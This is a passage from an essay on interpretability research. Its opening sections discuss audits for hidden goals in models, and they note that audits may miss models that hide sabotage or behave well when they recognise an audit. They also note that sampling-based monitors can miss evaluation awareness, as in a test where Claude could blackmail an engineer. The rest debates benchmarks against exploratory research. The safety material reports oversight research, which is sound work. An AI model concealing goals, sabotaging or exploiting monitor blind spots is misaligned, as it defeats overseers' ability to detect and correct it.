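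Auditors often also want to know whether the model would have acted differently in a different situation. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several activation-based methods, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### What carries over to deployment

When auditors find a problem in the model they are about to release and confirm it by other means, they don't need to extrapolate. The faulty training examples that led to the Russian answers were a real defect in Claude's training, regardless of the tool's average accuracy.

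Failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence. Marks told VentureBeat that developers might one day give a model to the best auditors, and that their failure to find a hidden goal would provide "some assurance". How much depends on how often they succeed when there is one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an auditor who never raises false alarms would find it 15% of the time. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to

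(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

With an auditor who succeeds 75% of the time, it would fall to about 2.7%. But this assumes that these success rates also hold for goals nobody planted, which no auditing game has measured.

A blind test can support a narrower assurance if its test models resemble the model being assessed. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably notice a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging Anthropic. They don't extend this conclusion to models that hide their sabotage or behave well because they recognise an audit.

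Tool rankings generalize less well, since on AuditBench they changed with how the models were trained. A tool that helped with many kinds of planted behaviour, under several kinds of training, would be more likely to work elsewhere than one that ranked first in a single auditing game.

Compute is another obstacle. An activation-to-text tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors can choose passages that look suspicious, but a monitor on a deployed model would have to sample or use a method that needs less compute. Sampling can miss a great deal. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 tokens from each transcript and found evaluation awareness less often than Claude had openly stated it.

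## Do shared tests discourage exploration and reward small improvements?

Even a valid test can harm research if people stop working on whatever it leaves out. Critics of leaderboards think interpretability is too young a field for researchers to know what to measure, and they expect competitors to spend their time on tiny gains. Defenders of testing can reply that free exploration has also misled researchers.

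### Studying a network like an organism

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described interpretability as a field whose researchers disagreed on what to study and how to judge the results. Some, mostly from deep learning, wanted a benchmark, while others, from human-computer interaction, preferred user studies. The paper proposed a third option, the standard of natural science, under which researchers would study a network as biologists study an organism, make factual claims about it, and try to prove those claims wrong.

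Researchers gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves at particular angles. When they generated images to make one of these neurons respond as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they rotated photographs that activated it, its response faded and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They also set the weights of a small circuit by hand, following their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. Any of these checks could have contradicted the claim, but they don't produce a score for comparing one interpretability method with another.

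The same approach turned up unexpected neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which probably helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. No benchmark designer could have made these neurons a target, because nobody knew to look for them. MIB's second track has the same limitation, since it tests whether methods find variables that its designers named in advance. I think this limitation is the best reason to protect exploration.

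Olah and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this approach. A claim about a few neurons is much narrower than a claim about the whole model, and they could only hope that small claims would eventually combine into large ones.

They also answered people who found such work unscientific by pointing to the history of the microscope. Microscopes made little difference to science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery involved no measurement, but biologists later built a science on it.

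### What a single score leaves out

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) apply this view to metrics. They begin with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points with the same averages, spread and correlation. On a graph, one set is a loose cloud around a straight line and another is a smooth curve. Someone who saw only the statistics would think the sets were alike.

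Mature sciences can rely on summary numbers because their researchers usually have only a few hypotheses to choose between. For example, physicists can test general relativity against a rival theory by finding a gravitational-wave measurement on which the two theories differ. A nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to know what powers the Sun couldn't have designed such a test, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is in a similar position. Researchers in the field still disagree about whether "feature" is a useful concept, so they first have to find out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number helps little with that.

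Olah and Jermyn also explain why researchers keep using such numbers. Scientists in every field can read a line plot, whereas richer data often needs custom visualisations. A standard plot is also easy to defend, because readers will accept it as science even if it turns out to be unhelpful. Some interpretability papers therefore define a metric, assert that it tracks a certain property, and measure it with great care, which is wasted effort if the metric doesn't track that property. Geng and colleagues later found such a case, in which the worse of two circuits scored higher on faithfulness.

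Olah and Jermyn want to keep measurement. They expect good metrics to develop from qualitative work and want researchers to treat new metrics sceptically.

### The tanh episode

Their main example is a mistake by their own team, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February describes. The usual penalty for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) pushes every active feature down equally hard, however strongly it is active. This makes the SAE sparse, but it also makes strong features weaker than they should be. The team tried a different penalty for each feature value x:

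(A/B) tanh(Bx)

This penalty has slope A at x = 0, so it still pushes a barely active feature towards zero. When Bx reaches 2, the slope is only about 7% of A, so a strongly active feature keeps almost its full value.

The new SAEs did better on the two standard measures, sparsity and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but the team found their features much harder to interpret. Many more features were active very often, some on over 10% of the data. The team tried a wide range of settings and several design changes, couldn't fix the problem, and put the idea aside.

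A leaderboard based on the two standard measures would have ranked these SAEs at or near the top. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found the reverse, a change that removed most of the very frequent features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

Anthropic's January *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends a recipe for training SAEs that again uses a tanh penalty, now combined with the JumpReLU design, but it doesn't compare the resulting features with the earlier ones. Inspecting the earlier SAEs had given the team good reason to reject them, but it concluded too early that the tanh approach was no longer promising.

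The team also kept using quantitative measures. *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, by Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues, used the training loss as "a useful proxy" for the quality of an SAE because they had no gold standard. Anthropic's August 2024 *Circuits Updates* describes evaluations of how interpretable the features are. Once someone had noticed the fault in the first tanh SAEs, it was easy to measure by counting the features that are active on more than a tenth of the data. The team had to look at the features to know what to count, but a shared test could then have checked every new design for the same fault.

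### When an observation is convincing by itself

If researchers can't rely on metrics, they need another way to tell a real finding from an illusion. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise that can't be an artefact of the measurement or come from anything else outside the object of study. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands what.

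Hooke's cells meet this standard because a flawed lens could not have produced such detailed and regular shapes. They would meet it even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and shown only the best one. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also meet it. The weights that connect a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one form a curve themselves, and this curve turns with the angle that the neuron detects. The pattern can't be chance, though people can argue about what it means.

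It is often hard to rule out that the structure in a result comes from something other than the model. Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, can look impressively structured, but Olah and Jermyn point out that some methods mostly reproduce the structure of the original image. The texts that activate a feature in a language model raise the same difficulty, since any text is also highly structured. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Several methods, for example, produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks.

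A finding can also be real but less general than it seems. *Zoom In* reported that InceptionV1 detects cars with one neuron and then, in the next layer, spreads that information over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Mixed neurons like these became a major reason for building SAEs. Cammarata, the paper's second author, later argued that the field had misread this kind of evidence. If Cammarata is right, researchers relied too heavily on a real finding about a few old networks. Measuring many networks in the same way could have revealed this sooner.

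### Curiosity and expected impact

The argument about exploration resumed in December 2025, after Google DeepMind's interpretability team urged researchers to choose projects by how they might help with safety. The organizers of a NeurIPS workshop asked David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, for his opinion. His response, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), tells a story about Venetian glass.

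Bau thinks AI offers an opportunity like the one Galileo had with the telescope, because people now have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart to study what thinking is. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo ground his own lenses from their glass and raised the magnification of a spyglass from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the spyglass at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

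Bau's lab also does practical work, such as studying how to detect deception, and he considers it most important to help people learn new things from AI. But he wants researchers to pursue basic questions even when they can't name a use for the answers.

One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long thought about whether the Earth moves around the Sun and hoped the telescope would help settle the question. Bau agreed and revised his text. The revised story is closer to the DeepMind team's position, because Galileo had an important question and a way to get evidence. The story also depends on an improvement that anyone could measure. A contest among lens grinders might have produced a telescope with twenty-fold magnification sooner, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to look at Jupiter.

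Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection in a comment on the DeepMind team's essay. He doubted that researchers should choose work by its expected impact or by whether it will produce useful results within ten years, because doing so steers them away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The objection also applies to leaderboards, because someone who competes for a score has accepted a definition of success before making any discovery.

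But Newton and Darwin are exceptional cases, and nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so people who see a way to reduce a risk step by step should generally prefer it.

The DeepMind team had anticipated the objection. It accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work and wants part of the field to do it, though its members disagree about how much. Ngo fears that planning is driving out curiosity. The team thinks researchers already do too much undirected work because many of them enjoy it most, and fears that this is displacing useful work. Neither has counted how researchers spend their time, so both are relying on impressions.

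As a compromise, the team limits exploration to about two weeks, and the researchers stop every few days to ask what they have found. If they reach the limit without finding a task on which their discovery makes a difference, they may extend the project once. The limit is longer when experiments take longer. The team says others can treat the limit as a reminder to check on the project and decide consciously whether to continue.

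Two weeks is very short compared with the thousands of hours that Olah and colleagues spent studying neurons, but the test at the end can be modest. If a project aims to understand something that matters for safety, the team accepts a prediction that could have turned out false. Olah and colleagues asked for the same kind of evidence when they said that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

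Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with fewer restrictions. It starts with an interesting question, such as what a chatbot's "assistant" persona consists of, or with a puzzling behaviour, as it did in its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then tries features, probes, steering and pre-written openings to the model's answers until it understands what is happening. The team uses objective tasks only at the end, to validate the result, because Lindsey is wary of concentrating on them earlier.

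Researchers can explore like this and still submit the result to a public benchmark. The benchmark becomes a problem if jobs, funding or publication depend so heavily on the ranking that few people can risk exploring.

### What happened in machine learning

Nearly all the systematic evidence on this question comes from machine learning in general, where benchmarks have been dominant for decades. It may not apply to interpretability.

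Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers concentrate on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue that the machine learning community helped to maintain, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If researchers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and x̄ is the average over n datasets, then

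G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues then multiplied G by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For a task with four datasets used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, G is 0.45 and the corrected value is 0.60.

By 2020, the median for real tasks was also 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for each task's size and age. The trend was weaker in language processing, and whether concentration rose there at all depended on their method of analysis. This exception matters because language processing is the branch closest to most current interpretability research.

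New datasets didn't necessarily lead researchers to use a wider range of datasets. In the median task, researchers had created 62.5% of the datasets specifically for that task, but about 58% of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. More than half of all uses were of datasets introduced by twelve institutions. Building more interpretability tests therefore may not make testing less narrow.

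Koch and colleagues regard some concentration on a few datasets as healthy, because a community has to work on the same dataset to learn whether that dataset is any good. Their study also counted datasets, not ideas. Many groups can try different ideas on the same dataset, so the figures don't show that benchmarks reduced exploration.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, studied the ideas in AI research using interviews, archives and computational analysis. They describe early AI research, from the 1950s to the late 1980s, as rich in theories and generously funded, with little oversight. Rival camps could not settle their disputes, projects fell short of their promises, and the field lost its funding. The US government then pushed researchers towards benchmarks, and progress sped up greatly. But benchmarks rewarded accurate predictions and little else,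 and researchers eventually concentrated on ever-larger deep learning models at the expense of other approaches.

Interpretability researchers study opaque networks partly because an earlier generation competed on benchmarks that rewarded accuracy alone, not explainability. Koch and Peterson say that cheaper computing, bigger datasets and investment by technology companies also played a large role in the rise of these networks.

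The history of shared tests can support either side. One account presents AI as a challenge to the belief that science needs undirected exploration, since AI progressed most dramatically after researchers gave up much of their freedom to set the agenda. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* takes a similar view, saying that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians advised locking test data away, but practitioners put it on the internet and competed over small improvements.

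Ngo, by contrast, thinks early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside to pursue "more legible metrics". He admits that such a theory is easy to fit to events afterwards. But if he is right, machine learning researchers built better systems by postponing the search for understanding. Interpretability researchers can't postpone it, because understanding is what they are trying to produce.

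Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, extend the criticism to research on safe and interpretable AI. They borrow the biological idea of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. For example, small jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also be put to new uses, but only if someone keeps working on them while they still look uncompetitive. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make researchers less likely to do so. In the late 1990s, for instance, support vector machines seemed to beat neural networks on benchmarks, and many researchers moved away from neural networks.

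They think the danger is greater for interpretability, because people have to decide together what counts as interpretable or safe. They would keep benchmarks but add other kinds of evaluation, long-term funding, and venues for work that is hard to compare.

Lotfi and colleagues' examples are all ideas that survived, and benchmarks sometimes helped. Neural networks returned to prominence by winning the ImageNet contest. In machine translation, Lotfi and colleagues say, benchmarks favoured older statistical methods and may have delayed neural ones. But researchers in that field also developed attention, the mechanism behind today's language models. Nobody can list the good ideas that benchmarks eliminated for ever, so we can't tell from the historical record how large the loss was.

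*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 110 publications on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks and found recurring complaints about bad incentives and gaming. But the review selected publications that were mainly about such problems, so the number doesn't show how common the problems are.

### Reuse before the leaderboard

There seems to be no similar count of tasks and models in interpretability papers, so nobody can say precisely how narrow the field is or whether it has become narrower. The field already relied on a few tasks before the MIB leaderboard appeared in 2025. Wang and colleagues published the Mary and John circuit in 2022, and Arad and colleagues cite three further studies of the task from 2023 and 2024. Arad and colleagues say the task is popular because even small models do it well.

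A familiar task is also convenient. The prompts already exist, researchers can check a new method against a known circuit, and reviewers don't need the task explained. Researchers would have these reasons to reuse a task even if nobody published rankings.

MIB may prolong the habit, since *Circuit Fingerprints* took its Mary and John prompts from the benchmark. But MIB also gave researchers a reason to try something else by including multiple-choice questions, which only a few interpretability papers had studied, and a model about 70 times as large as GPT-2 small.

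In the 2025 competition, all three teams in the circuit track tried the multiple-choice questions about colours, at least on Qwen-2.5. All three also entered the Mary and John task on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, the two smallest models, but only one entered it on Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1. This could mean that competitors prefer small, familiar models, but larger ones also need more computing power, and the teams had only eleven weeks. The team that entered featurizers did work on Llama-3.1.

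The work on SAEs in 2024 is a clearer case of narrowing. Several groups designed SAEs to improve the same trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, although no official ranking required it. The DeepMind team had hoped to find out whether SAEs could give an interpretable representation of any activation, but later felt it had learned little about this in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs. A number that everyone reports can evidently shape research as a leaderboard does, so getting rid of leaderboards wouldn't remove the pressure to improve it.

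### Were the competition entries just tuning?

The 2025 entries mostly made modest gains, and the ensembles best fit the complaint that shared tests reward small improvements. They combined the scores of existing methods, and their success suggests that those methods make partly different mistakes. This helps someone who wants a better circuit, but it explains little about what circuits are like.

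Nikankin and colleagues, who worked on edge selection, barely improved on the usual scores but learned more than their scores reflect. They found that some connections switch between helpful and harmful depending on the sample of prompts, which matters to anyone interpreting a single connection in a published circuit. Their results also suggest that researchers should work on scoring connections better rather than on selecting them. Arad and colleagues speculate that dropping unstable connections excludes parts of the model with strong but inconsistent effects, but nobody has tested this yet.

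Brunello and colleagues' path scoring method was the most distinctive idea, but it worked well only on GPT-2 small. Lotfi and colleagues fear that a benchmark will eliminate this sort of work, because a new idea must immediately compete with methods that others have refined for years. The workshop still published the method, so other researchers can develop it.

The organisers' findings include no new explanation of how any of the models does its task. Arad and colleagues instead ask for more detailed comparisons to find out when and why each method works. The competition therefore taught researchers about their methods but gave them only hints about circuits. That is reasonable for a contest between methods, but nobody should expect one to produce discoveries like those in *Zoom In*.

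The size of an improvement is a poor guide to its value. Nikankin and colleagues' entry made tiny gains but was among the most informative. Matryoshka Attribution later took a huge lead on MIB's circuit leaderboard, partly by overshooting the model's behaviour, which the scoring rule rewards. Competitors would gain less from exploiting such flaws if the organisers made the rule stricter whenever someone exposed one, as Leo Gao recommends for interpretability metrics in general.
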